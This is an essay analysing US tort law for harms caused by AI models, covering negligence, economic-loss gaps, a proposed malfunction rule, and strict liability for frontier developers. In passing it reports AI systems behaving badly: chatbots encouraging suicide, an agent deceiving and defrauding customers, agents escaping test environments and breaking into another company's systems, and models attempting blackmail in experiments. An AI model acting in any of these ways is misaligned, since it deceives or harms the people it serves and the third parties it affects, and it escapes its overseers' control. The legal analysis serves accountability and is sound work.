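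The precedents considerably weaken Weil's objection but do not eliminate it, because judges apply them unevenly and a plaintiff cannot know in advance whether her judge will. Much of the difficulty would also remain under strict liability. OpenAI alleges that Adam Raine was already mentally ill, and under either rule his parents would have to prove that the chatbot caused his death. Ramakrishnan even suggests that strict liability could make causation harder to prove. Judges are often lenient about causation when they have seen strong evidence of carelessness, and a plaintiff who did not have to prove carelessness might lose that advantage. He admits this is speculative, and a plaintiff with good evidence of carelessness would presumably present it anyway.

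### When someone else, or the model itself, comes between

If a criminal used the model, the developer can argue that the crime broke the causal chain, but modern courts usually reject this argument when the defendant's carelessness was its failure to guard against such a crime. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers working at a school stole chemicals from its unsecured laboratory and left them in some bushes, where an eight-year-old found them and was badly burned. New York's highest court held the school board liable because it had a duty to secure the chemicals against this sort of theft. A developer that stored dangerous model weights carelessly could expect to be held liable too if a thief used them to cause harm.

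Courts have ruled for suppliers whose products were used in catastrophic crimes. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the company that had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled that the bombers' crime had broken the causal chain. It reasoned that the company had no reason to expect the attack because very few people could build such a complicated bomb. A developer whose model helped a terrorist would rely heavily on this case. But the court's reasoning works against the developer if the model supplies the missing expertise, because the more the model can help, the more people are capable of the crime.

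Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it released a model openly and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. But he says no court would hold Meta liable if Chinese companies learned from the same release, their progress pushed OpenAI to hurry, and OpenAI then released a system that injured someone. In his view, tort law therefore cannot deter this kind of indirect harm.

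The law is less settled on how novel a chain of events must be for the developer to escape liability. Weil has proposed that courts define foreseeability broadly when deciding how far liability extends. For autonomous agents, Abungu proposes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts decide duty using clear rules that favor plaintiffs. Courts would also reject the defense that a harm was unforeseeable merely because the agent reached it by an obscure route. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and causation, which would keep liability from extending too far.

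Misuse also raises the simpler factual question of whether the criminal needed the model. A skilled hacker who used it to save an afternoon would probably have attacked anyway, but a novice who could not have written the code without it would not have. Chat logs could settle the question for a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model has none. The same difficulty arises under strict liability.

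A victim who wins may still not be paid in full, because the criminal shares the blame and seldom has money. Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole judgment from any one defendant. In states that divide liability by fault, she can collect only each defendant's share. If a jury assigned 80% of the fault for a $10 million injury to the criminal and 20% to the developer, she could collect only $2 million from the developer. Companies that fine-tune or sell the model may also share the fault. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, points out that contracts limiting liability further distance AI companies from the harm they cause.

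When no human comes between the developer and the injury, the developer may try to blame the model. Air Canada tried something similar in 2024, after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about a fare. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars this defense for any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system.

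Under the statute, the plaintiff must still establish a duty and prove carelessness, and a developer may still offer evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else, such as a human criminal, was at fault. Defendants will probably rephrase the forbidden defense as an argument about foreseeability, and courts will have to distinguish the two. The forbidden defense seems uncommon so far. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had answered a claim about dangerous model behavior by calling the behavior impossible to predict or prevent. The defendants claimed instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

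### Losses that negligence does not cover

The discussion so far assumes bodily injury or property damage. Courts generally do not award negligence damages for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to the plaintiff's person or property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company chartering the ship could not use it during repairs. The Supreme Court denied the charterer compensation because it did not own the ship. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly certified a company's books, and a lender that relied on the audit lost its money. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence, mainly because the potential claims had no clear limit.

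California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, still applies the rule. In 2019 the state's highest court refused compensation to local businesses that lost customers when a 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. A cyberattack by a runaway agent could cause similar losses. If the agent wrecked a hospital's machines, the hospital could recover for the machines and the income it lost as a result, but a pharmacy across the street that lost customers while the hospital was closed could not recover. Courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property, so even the hospital's claim might fail if the agent had harmed only its files.

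There are exceptions for special relationships, such as the one between an accountant and a client. Courts make similarly narrow exceptions for emotional harm without physical injury. A mother who sees a careless driver kill her child can often recover, as can someone who was nearly hit. So can the relatives of someone whose body an undertaker mishandled. But a New Jersey court held in 2011 that a restaurant owed no duty of care to vegetarians who were distressed to find that it had served them meat. Ramakrishnan worries that courts would also find no duty of care to a child if a chatbot drew her into sexual conversations and left her severely distressed but physically unharmed.

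Ramakrishnan's clearest example of the gap is an AI sales agent that, because of its developer's carelessness, lies to a customer and defrauds her. If a human salesman had done this, she could sue him for deceit. She cannot sue the model, because it is not a legal person. A deceit claim against the developer or the business that used the agent would fail, because neither of them lied knowingly or recklessly. That leaves negligence, which generally does not cover purely economic losses like hers. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

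He compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts predicting the market. Anyone who loses money by following the parrot's advice has no claim against its owner, even if the owner could have foreseen the loss. The existing rules on economic loss do not distinguish between the parrot and the sales agent, though most people would see an enormous difference between them.

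The customer may still be able to recover the price from the business, because contract law usually lets a buyer cancel a purchase she made in reliance on an important false statement, even an innocent one. The Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake because the airline owed its customer a duty of care, and an American court might find a similar special relationship. Recovery is much harder if the business is bankrupt or the agent defrauded a stranger, because the victim would then need a claim against the developer.

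Negligence also leaves other kinds of losses uncovered. Ramakrishnan imagines a shop's AI security agent that locks the doors and detains an innocent shopper. False imprisonment is an intentional tort, and most courts do not recognize a negligent version of it. He also imagines an agent that repeatedly breaks into a company's database without damaging anything. The company spends heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself, but tort law generally gives it no claim for that expense.

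Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would not fill these gaps, because under the Third Restatement it also covers only physical harm. Under either rule, the customer and the shopper would still need a new legal duty.

### A duty borrowed from crimes and intentional torts

Ramakrishnan would establish that duty within negligence law. Courts would require developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them. The defrauded customer would still have to prove that the developer was careless, but the economic-loss rule would no longer defeat her claim.

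He considers broader duties and rejects them. A general duty to avoid causing emotional distress would let users sue when a company retired a model they had grown attached to, and some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. A general duty not to enable fraud would expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former student committed fraud. Tying the duty to what the agent itself did avoids both results.

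Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for imposing it on developers. Leading companies promised governments, including the White House in 2023, that they would guard against dangerous models, and they should not now deny responsibility. Courts have created new torts before when the law fell behind ordinary morality, as they did for invasions of privacy. They have also been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on someone else's care. The argument from promises is the weakest, since few victims relied on the promises and it does not apply to companies that made none.

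His best argument is that the developer made the agent. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), an investment bank's employee defrauded a charity that was not the bank's client. New York's highest court let the charity sue the bank for careless supervision because it alleged that the bank knew or should have known the employee was likely to commit fraud. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic. Developers have also had a warning, because they have seen their models deceive people in tests. They also shaped the agent's character far more than any employer shapes an employee's.

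*Moore* does not resolve one difficulty with the proposal. Fraud requires that the speaker know a statement is false or not care whether it is true. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, a court would have to decide whether a comparable human would have been lying or just mistaken, and only the lie would trigger the new duty. Companies already have trouble explaining why their models say false things, so the models' opacity, which courts could largely ignore when deciding breach, might become a problem again here. A court could look only at outward behavior, such as whether the agent hid contrary information or changed its story when questioned. That would work in flagrant cases but leave losses from many ordinary errors uncompensated.

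Some existing torts are harder to extend to AI than others. Publicly disclosing private facts is a tort only if the defendant was at least reckless, so holding a developer liable for a careless leak by its model would expand the law considerably, though Ramakrishnan still favors it. He is more tentative about liability to victims who trusted an AI agent unreasonably, and to customers who relied on offers that a malfunctioning agent had no authority to make. He suggests narrower duties for testing firms, data suppliers and cloud providers, which might apply only to gross negligence or recklessness, and perhaps immunity for nonprofit testers.

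### A malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan's other reform would make breach easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the plaintiff could take her case to the jury on the model's behavior alone, without an expert or internal documents. The jury could then infer that the developer had been careless, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find the developer careless unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care.

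The rule resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The classic case is *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong, but the court let him recover because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Products liability has a similar rule that lets a jury infer a defect from an obvious malfunction.

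One traditional version of *res ipsa* requires that the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control reveals little about whether an AI developer was careless. The Third Restatement instead requires that accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence by people in the defendant's position. That test suits AI cases better but gives judges little guidance about models, so he suggests more specific tests. A court could treat a model's behavior as a malfunction if it would be a serious crime or intentional tort in a human, or if it violated a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. The court could also leave "malfunction" undefined until courts had decided more cases.

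Encouraging a user to kill himself would qualify under either test. So would validating a killer's delusions, as ChatGPT allegedly did in the First County Bank case. Ramakrishnan contrasts these cases with that of a user who truthfully says he is a lawyer researching AI liability, obtains information about suicide methods and then kills himself. The chatbot contributed to his death but did nothing that people would regard as a malfunction, so his family would need other evidence of carelessness.

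Assuming that the plaintiff has proved causation and damage, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Plaintiff proves only the malfunction | Evidence about care is evenly balanced | Developer proves it took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, without *res ipsa* | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer wins |
| Malfunction rule, milder version | Jury may decide either way | Developer wins | Developer wins |
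| Malfunction rule, stronger version | Plaintiff wins | Plaintiff wins | Developer wins |
| Strict liability | Plaintiff wins | Plaintiff wins | Plaintiff wins |

Even the stronger version is still formally negligence, because a careful developer can win, but in practice it would come close to strict liability for the worst malfunctions. Few juries would excuse a company whose chatbot had urged a child to die, however well it had documented its testing. Ramakrishnan accepts that his rule would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability, and he is open to a strict liability rule limited to egregious malfunctions. He prefers the negligence version partly because it would also cover models that were never sold, such as those a company uses internally.

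A reasonable objection to the rule is that plaintiffs would investigate less. When they have to prove carelessness, they uncover documents that regulators and the public would not otherwise see, and private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls in this way. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unfair to burden an injured person for the public's benefit. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. The detailed allegations in the suits against OpenAI support that expectation.

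A more serious problem is that malfunctions may not be good evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and their models have equal numbers of users. Careful developers' models encourage suicide once in every million conversations, and careless developers' models do so five times. Careless developers then account for five of every six such incidents, so a jury can reasonably infer carelessness. But if care reduces the rate only from five to four, careless developers account for just five of every nine incidents, and the inference is barely better than chance.

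On the same figures, the malfunction rule would not solve the problem of causation. In the first case, care would have prevented four of the careless developers' five incidents, so their carelessness probably caused any given injury. In the second, care would have prevented only one of the five. A plaintiff could benefit from the rule, persuade the jury that the developer was careless and still lose, unless the court also relaxed the proof of causation, as in *Zuchowicz*. The less developers know about making models safe, the more often this will happen, and the stronger Weil's case for strict liability becomes.

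It is also unclear how the rule would apply to misuse. Ramakrishnan suggests at one point that a malfunction might mean behavior contrary to the developer's specific intentions. That definition would cover almost every case in which a criminal tricks a model past its safeguards and gets its help, because the developer tried to prevent that. Courts would do better to exclude such cases, or at least require more evidence, because even careful developers have not been able to make unbreakable safeguards.

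## The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities

Proof of reasonable care defeats a negligence claim, even under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, but it is no defense under the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts have applied the doctrine to few activities, most of which involve explosives, poisons, fuel or large amounts of water.

### From Rylands v. Fletcher to the Restatements

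In 1860, John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts beneath the site and failed to seal them. When the reservoir filled, the water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine next door. Rylands himself had not been careless, but an English court held him liable in 1866 because a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at his own peril. The House of Lords affirmed the decision in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), where Lord Cairns spoke of a "non-natural" use of land. Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, points out that courts never worked out what that phrase meant.

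American judges disagreed about *Rylands*. New York's highest court rejected it in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), after a paper mill's steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbor's property. The court thought society needed factories, dams and railroads, and that the neighbor was compensated by sharing in their benefits and by being free to run a boiler himself. Tilley cites historical research by Jed Shugerman, who found that a significant majority of states had accepted *Rylands* by the early twentieth century. Many treatises nevertheless give the impression that most American courts rejected it.

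The First Restatement turned the case law into a general test in 1938. An activity was "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was not a matter of common usage. The Second Restatement replaced this definition in 1977 with six factors in section 520:

- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
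- (b) the likelihood that any resulting harm will be great;
- (c) the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care;
- (d) the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- (e) the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it is carried on;
- (f) the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The judge, not the jury, weighs these factors. An activity does not need to satisfy all of them, but great danger alone is seldom enough. In *New Meadows v. Washington Water Power* (1984), gas from a damaged underground pipe collected in a house and exploded when a man lit his stove. Washington's highest court refused to hold the gas company strictly liable, because reasonable care could make such pipes safe. Justice Pearson added in a concurrence that factors (a) and (b) cannot support strict liability on their own.

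Under factors (e) and (f), whether an activity is abnormally dangerous depends on local circumstances. According to the commentary to section 520, courts in Texas and Oklahoma did not regard a properly run rural oil well as abnormally dangerous, but California imposed strict liability for a well in a crowded part of Los Angeles. Place matters less for software that runs everywhere, and *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson 2024) proposes dropping factors (d) and (e) for AI.

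Tilley argues that William Prosser, the Second Restatement's reporter, wrote the factors to keep strict liability narrow. Factor (f) in particular lets a judge excuse a dangerous activity because it is useful, although usefulness is already part of the negligence calculation. A plaintiff who relies on strict liability may still have to argue about the activity's benefits.

The Third Restatement, published in 2010, returned to a shorter test. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it meets both of these requirements:

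1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common usage.

A risk can be highly significant because harm is unusually likely or would be unusually severe, so an activity that rarely causes harm may still qualify if an accident would be disastrous. "Everyone involved" includes potential victims and third parties, so strict liability does not apply if ordinary precautions by everyone, including them, could make the activity reasonably safe.

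The number of companies that carry on an activity does not settle whether it is in common usage. According to the commentary, electricity transmission is in common usage even though a single company may do all of it, because the wires reach nearly every building and most people are connected to them.

Shavell (2024) considers the second requirement a serious mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that is widespread, and such activities can do a great deal of harm. His reasons are mainly economic. The requirement is easier to defend as fair, since people who all take part in a risky activity also share its benefits.

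### Which test the states use

Most courts that have chosen a Restatement test still use the Second Restatement's factors, and few have formally adopted section 20. In the largest states and in Washington, which supplies several of the leading cases, the position is roughly as follows:

| State | Position | Leading decision |
|---|---|---|
| California | The highest court used the First Restatement's test in 1948. Appeals courts have since generally weighed the six factors but still call the category "ultrahazardous". | *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948) |
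| New York | Six factors | *Doundoulakis v. Town of Hempstead* (1977) |
| Florida | Appeals courts accept *Rylands* and weigh the six factors | *Cities Service v. State* (1975) |
| Illinois | Six factors | *In re Chicago Flood Litigation* (1997) |
| Washington | Six factors | *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991) |
| Texas | Courts have generally refused to adopt the doctrine | *Turner v. Big Lake Oil* (1936) |

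The Texas Supreme Court rejected *Rylands* in a case about salt water that escaped from an oil company's ponds. It thought the English rule was unsuitable for a dry state where people depended on stored water.

### How courts apply the tests

Blasting is the easiest activity to classify as abnormally dangerous. In the 1920s, a construction company building a highway dynamited a mountainside and repeatedly threw rock onto a railroad's tracks. In a 1927 decision that Tilley describes, a federal appeals court called the work "intrinsically dangerous" and held the company liable without asking whether it had been negligent.

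For many years, New York courts held blasters strictly liable for damage from flying rock but required proof of negligence when only the shock wave did the damage. The state's highest court abandoned that distinction in *Spano v. Perini* (1969). Tunnel builders in Brooklyn had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage and wrecked it. The court accepted that blasting was lawful and often necessary, but thought the question was whether the blaster or the innocent neighbor should bear the cost of the damage.

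Maine's highest court adopted the Second Restatement's rule in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009) but sent the case back because the parties still disputed whether the blasting had caused the damage to the plaintiffs' house.

In *Luthringer*, the California Supreme Court applied strict liability to fumigation with cyanide gas. An exterminator had released the gas to kill vermin in the basement of a commercial building in Sacramento, and it seeped into a pharmacy and poisoned an employee who had come to open the store. The court reasoned that the gas was deadly in small amounts and so penetrating that it was likely to leak however carefully the exterminator sealed the space. Although exterminators often used the gas, the court did not consider its use common, because they were few and did specialized work that the general public did not do.

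In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of gasoline broke loose from a truck near Olympia, Washington, and fell onto the road below. Carol House, aged 17, drove into the spilled gasoline and died when it exploded. A jury found the driver and his employer not negligent, but Washington's highest court held that hauling gasoline in such quantities was abnormally dangerous. It distinguished this cargo from the fuel that drivers commonly carry in their cars' tanks. The court was also concerned that such explosions tend to destroy the evidence of what went wrong, so a negligence rule would often leave victims without compensation.

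In *Klein v. Pyrodyne*, the same court again treated the destruction of evidence as a reason for strict liability. At a Fourth of July show in 1987, a fireworks shell flew sideways for about 500 feet and exploded near the crowd, burning Danny Klein and injuring his eyes. The Kleins blamed the way the company had set up its launching tubes, while the company blamed a defective shell. The court found that factors (a) to (d) favored strict liability and were enough to impose it. Factors (e) and (f) did not favor it, because the fairground was a suitable place for fireworks and Americans value them on the Fourth of July.

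*Klein* also explains factor (c). Fireworks companies can greatly reduce the risk by following safety rules, but they cannot remove it. The court required only that a high degree of risk remain after reasonable care, so a defendant does not escape strict liability just by showing that its precautions reduce the risk.

### Indiana Harbor and preventable accidents

The best-known case in which a court refused to apply the doctrine arose from a chemical spill near Chicago. In January 1979, American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid used to make plastics, into a railroad tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a rail yard run by the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes. The railroad spent $981,022.75 on the cleanup and sued Cyanamid to recover it.

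The federal trial court ruled for the railroad in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1987). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1987), the judge gave weight to the homes beside the yard and to how poisonous the chemical was. He considered the risk great even if spills were unlikely, because a spill could do so much damage.

In 1990, the appeals court reversed that ruling in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner. Posner wrote that the law classifies activities, not substances, as abnormally dangerous. The leak was not caused by corrosion from the acrylonitrile or by any of its other properties. Somebody had maintained or inspected the tank car badly, and ordinary care would have prevented the spill. He saw no reason why negligence law could not deal with that kind of accident. He also doubted that strict liability would make shippers avoid cities, because the railroad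 network runs through them and long detours would create risks of their own. The railroad could still try to prove that Cyanamid had been negligent.

Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, attributes the courts' disagreement to how they interpreted the Restatement's factors and applied them to the facts. Judges having that much freedom is worrying when the facts were largely agreed. The trial judge focused on how bad a spill would be, while Posner focused on whether care could prevent one.

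Posner's approach has a serious weakness if courts take it too far, because somebody could have prevented most accidents, including the one in *Siegler*, where a sounder trailer would not have broken loose. Section 20 provides a better test, which is whether much risk remains when people take reasonable care. *Siegler* also differs from Posner's case because the defendants were hauling the gasoline themselves and the explosion destroyed evidence. Cyanamid had handed its chemical to a railroad, and investigators could examine the tank car afterward.

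### How an activity leaves the category

An activity's classification can change as the technology develops. The First Restatement treated flying as ultrahazardous in 1938. Many states had already passed statutes making aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. The Second Restatement kept a special rule for ground damage, but by then many states had returned to negligence.

In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane's engine quit and the pilot crash-landed on a man's garage in Seattle. Washington's highest court refused to apply strict liability. Flying had become common and much safer, so the court saw no good reason to treat it differently from other transport. The garage owner would have to prove negligence, although he could have done no more to protect himself than a victim in 1938.

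Courts never classed driving as an abnormally dangerous activity. Early plaintiffs compared cars to locomotives, dynamite and ferocious animals, but judges rejected the comparison, as Tilley recounts. A Georgia court wrote in 1907 that the danger came from ferocious drivers, since a car was usually harmless until a person intervened. Driving has since killed far more people than blasting. The history of cars and aircraft suggests that plaintiffs have a better chance of winning strict liability for a new technology while it is still rare.

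### Sellers, criminals and unexpected harm

The doctrine usually applies to the person who carries on the dangerous activity, not to the company that sold the equipment. A blaster can be strictly liable for using dynamite, but the manufacturer is generally not liable merely for selling it. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a shooting victim argued that selling handguns to the public was abnormally dangerous. Oregon's highest court disagreed because the danger came from misuse of the guns and was not inherent in selling them. The commentary to section 20 takes the same position. Ramakrishnan considers this rule a serious obstacle to strict liability for companies that release AI models.

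*Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985) arose after a man shot a grocery clerk with a cheap handgun during a robbery. Maryland's highest court agreed that selling handguns was not an abnormally dangerous activity, but it created a separate form of strict liability for makers of small, cheap guns used mainly in crime. The state legislature abolished that liability in 1988.

Someone who carries on the activity himself has much less protection when another person contributes to the accident. Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, he remains liable even if a third party's negligence or recklessness causes the harm. The section does not address harm that a third party causes intentionally.

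In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's highest court held the companies responsible for stored explosives strictly liable after thieves set them off. The thieves had broken into a storage site near Anchorage and blown up about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings up to two miles away. The court reasoned that theft was a foreseeable danger of storing explosives. It also declined to apply the Second Restatement's six factors to stored explosives and preferred the First Restatement's flat rule, under which the site's remoteness would not matter. The decision is probably the closest precedent for the theft of something dangerous that its owner never meant to release.

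Strict liability covers only harm that results from the kind of risk that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), a company was blasting to build a logging road two and a quarter miles from a mink farm. The noise and vibration frightened the mother minks, and they killed their kittens. Washington's highest court refused to apply strict liability because the loss resulted from the minks' nervous temperament rather than from the flying debris and destructive shock waves that make blasting abnormally dangerous. At that distance, the noise and vibration were no worse than many ordinary disturbances.

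The Third Restatement also bars strict liability claims by people who come near the activity to benefit from it. On one reading, this exception would have defeated the Kleins' claim, because they had gone to watch the fireworks. It would give a chatbot company an argument against its own users, but not against a stranger the chatbot harmed.

### Why careful people should sometimes pay

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher gave an influential account of why a blaster who took every reasonable precaution should still have to pay for the harm he causes. He argued that people should compensate those they injure by imposing one-sided, or "nonreciprocal", risks on them. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither should have to pay the other unless he was careless. But a pilot also endangers the people below, who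 pose no comparable risk to him, so Fletcher would make him compensate anyone he injures there regardless of fault.

Reciprocity of risk explains *Rylands* well, because Fletcher's coal mine could not have flooded Rylands's reservoir. It also explains why common usage matters, since drivers expose one another to similar risks. But it does not fully explain why courts still require a pedestrian to prove negligence, when the driver endangers him far more than he endangers the driver. Nor does it fully account for flying, whose risks remained one-sided after it became common. Courts evidently consider how large a risk is and how accustomed people are to it, as well as who imposes it on whom.

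An older argument is that a dangerous business should pay for the harm it causes. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine traveling on a public road burned a farmer's haystack. The owner had complied with the statutes governing such engines, but an English appeals court still made him pay. Lord Justice Bramwell reasoned that if the engine earned a profit, its owner could afford to compensate the farmer, and that the public was better off without the engine if it did not earn enough to cover the damage.

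Bramwell's argument is appealing when the company profits from a danger and the victim does not. But it is broader than American law accepts, because it would apply equally to a trucking company or anyone else who uses a common but dangerous machine for profit. Ramakrishnan's concern about benefits that nobody pays for also applies here, because those benefits make profit a poor measure of whether an activity is worth having.

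Tilley rejects both the focus on profit and the assumption that a careful defendant has done nothing wrong. In her view, tort law requires people to notice others, understand their situation and adjust to avoid hurting them. Someone who hands a task over to dynamite gives up the chance to do this, because an explosion cannot change course when a person walks into its path. She regards that choice as a wrong in itself, even if it was reasonable and the method is usually safe. She would apply negligence to a driver who controls a car, because he can still respond to a pedestrian.

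Tilley extends the argument to AI. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her, but the software failed to classify her as a person. Tilley would apply negligence to that accident because Uber had put a human operator in the car to take over in an emergency. She would hold a company strictly liable for such a death if it had left the driving entirely to the software.

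Tilley applies the same distinction to her other examples. The Associated Press published an automated story that mistook a Netflix stock split for a fall in the share price, and no editor checked it first. A facial recognition system that controlled the doors of a New York housing complex locked out some residents. Tilley favors strict liability in both cases. She would apply negligence to the Detroit police who wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition match, because officers made the final decision.

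Tilley's theory explains why courts distinguished early cars from dynamite, but it changes the usual meaning of danger. The Restatements require a large risk, whereas she would call even a very safe machine extraordinarily dangerous if it could not respond to people as a human would. An automatic elevator might meet that test, and would then avoid strict liability only because the doctrine also requires an activity to be uncommon. She accepts that self-driving cars might likewise escape strict liability once most drivers used them. The examples of the false story and the locked doors are further from current law, because section 20 covers only physical harm.

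## Whether training or deploying frontier models is abnormally dangerous

No American court appears to have decided whether training, using or releasing an AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity. Plaintiffs have relied on other claims. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that an AI chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. Her claims include strict products liability, negligence and public nuisance, but not abnormally dangerous activity (Stone, 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*). Porcaro wrote in July 2026 that someone would eventually bring that claim. The law professor Matthew Tokson calls the law on escaped AI agents "all a bit unwritten" in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* The first judge to hear the claim will have to reason by analogy from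 cases about dynamite, gasoline and guns.

### The arguments for strict liability

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) compared frontier developers to people who blast rock or keep tigers. His *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* returned to the wild-animal comparison in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The law on animals is separate from the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities and simpler to apply. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it mauls a neighbor, and the judge does not weigh any factors. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous.

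An agent that escapes a test environment is like a tiger, because it acts on its own and its keeper cannot be sure what it will do. Most models are more like dogs, since people use them every day without injury. Even under the rule for dogs, a developer would be strictly liable if its own tests had shown that a model tended to break into other people's systems. But these rules cover only animals, so a court could borrow their reasoning without being bound by them.

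Weil's formal argument follows section 20 of the Third Restatement. He writes that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage because they require enormous computing resources. That leaves the question of whether these activities still pose a highly significant risk when developers take reasonable care. Weil believes they do, because such care may not sufficiently reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its makers did not intend). But he concedes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation".

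*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should ...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that even Weil accepts that advanced AI is "super unlikely" to fit the legal definition. Weil replied that this misstated his view. He does not expect courts to reach strict liability by applying existing doctrine mechanically, but he thinks extending the doctrine to advanced AI would fit its purpose. He says courts should do so if they are persuaded that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction.

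Weil rightly distinguishes predicting what judges will do from recommending what they should do, but his reply offers little help to a plaintiff in a trial court, where judges usually leave substantial changes in the law to higher courts. He also makes the plaintiff's task needlessly hard. The gasoline in *Siegler* threatened only the people near the truck, so a plaintiff should not have to persuade a judge that AI could end humanity. A serious risk of deadly attacks on hospitals, for example, would be enough.

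Henson applies the Second Restatement's six factors to a tool for choosing which patients should receive extra care, not to a frontier model. The tool favored White patients over Black patients, and she concludes that using it may be abnormally dangerous. Her example is weak because the tool's makers could have removed much of the danger through reasonable care, by testing the tool for bias and correcting it.

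Her comparison with nuclear energy is more useful for frontier models. She points out that the creators of both technologies acknowledged that their inventions could do enormous harm in ways nobody fully understood. She cites *In re Hanford* (2008), in which a federal appeals court applied strict liability to companies that made plutonium for the government and released radioactive material into the air. A technology can therefore qualify as abnormally dangerous even if only a few firms operate it and the government badly wants the result.

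But Henson's emphasis on AI's unpredictability could hurt a plaintiff, because Section 20 covers only foreseeable risks. She would do better to argue that the type of harm, such as an attack on a power grid, is foreseeable, even though nobody can tell when the safeguards will fail. Blasters similarly know that rock may fly but not which stone will hit someone.

### How much risk remains after reasonable care

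Developers' own statements are good evidence of how severe the harm could be. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had warned in June, in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, that misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities without safeguards could cause "serious damage." In the system card, the safety report published with Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

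These statements mostly describe what a model could do without safeguards, whereas section 20 concerns the risk that remains when safeguards are in place. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing it, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Fable 5 passes questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Both companies evidently considered the remaining risk acceptable. A judge could therefore accept the Critical rating as strong evidence of severity and still require separate evidence that the safeguards are likely to fail.

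Plaintiffs have some evidence of that kind. The UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Weil quotes a 2024 letter to California lawmakers in which Anthropic called AI safety "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". A company can follow best practices in such a field and still release a dangerous model. The evidence that models might cause harm on their own initiative is harder to interpret. Models have attempted blackmail and even murder in artificial experiments, but Ramakrishnan notes that researchers disagree about what those experiments prove.

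A developer's defense against negligence could also help the plaintiff argue for strict liability. If the company proves that it took every reasonable precaution and the model still helped destroy a power station, it has given an example of harm that reasonable care did not prevent. The company could correctly reply that one accident does not establish a high risk. But arguing that its safeguards are normally reliable would probably invite the jury to infer that it had been careless this time.

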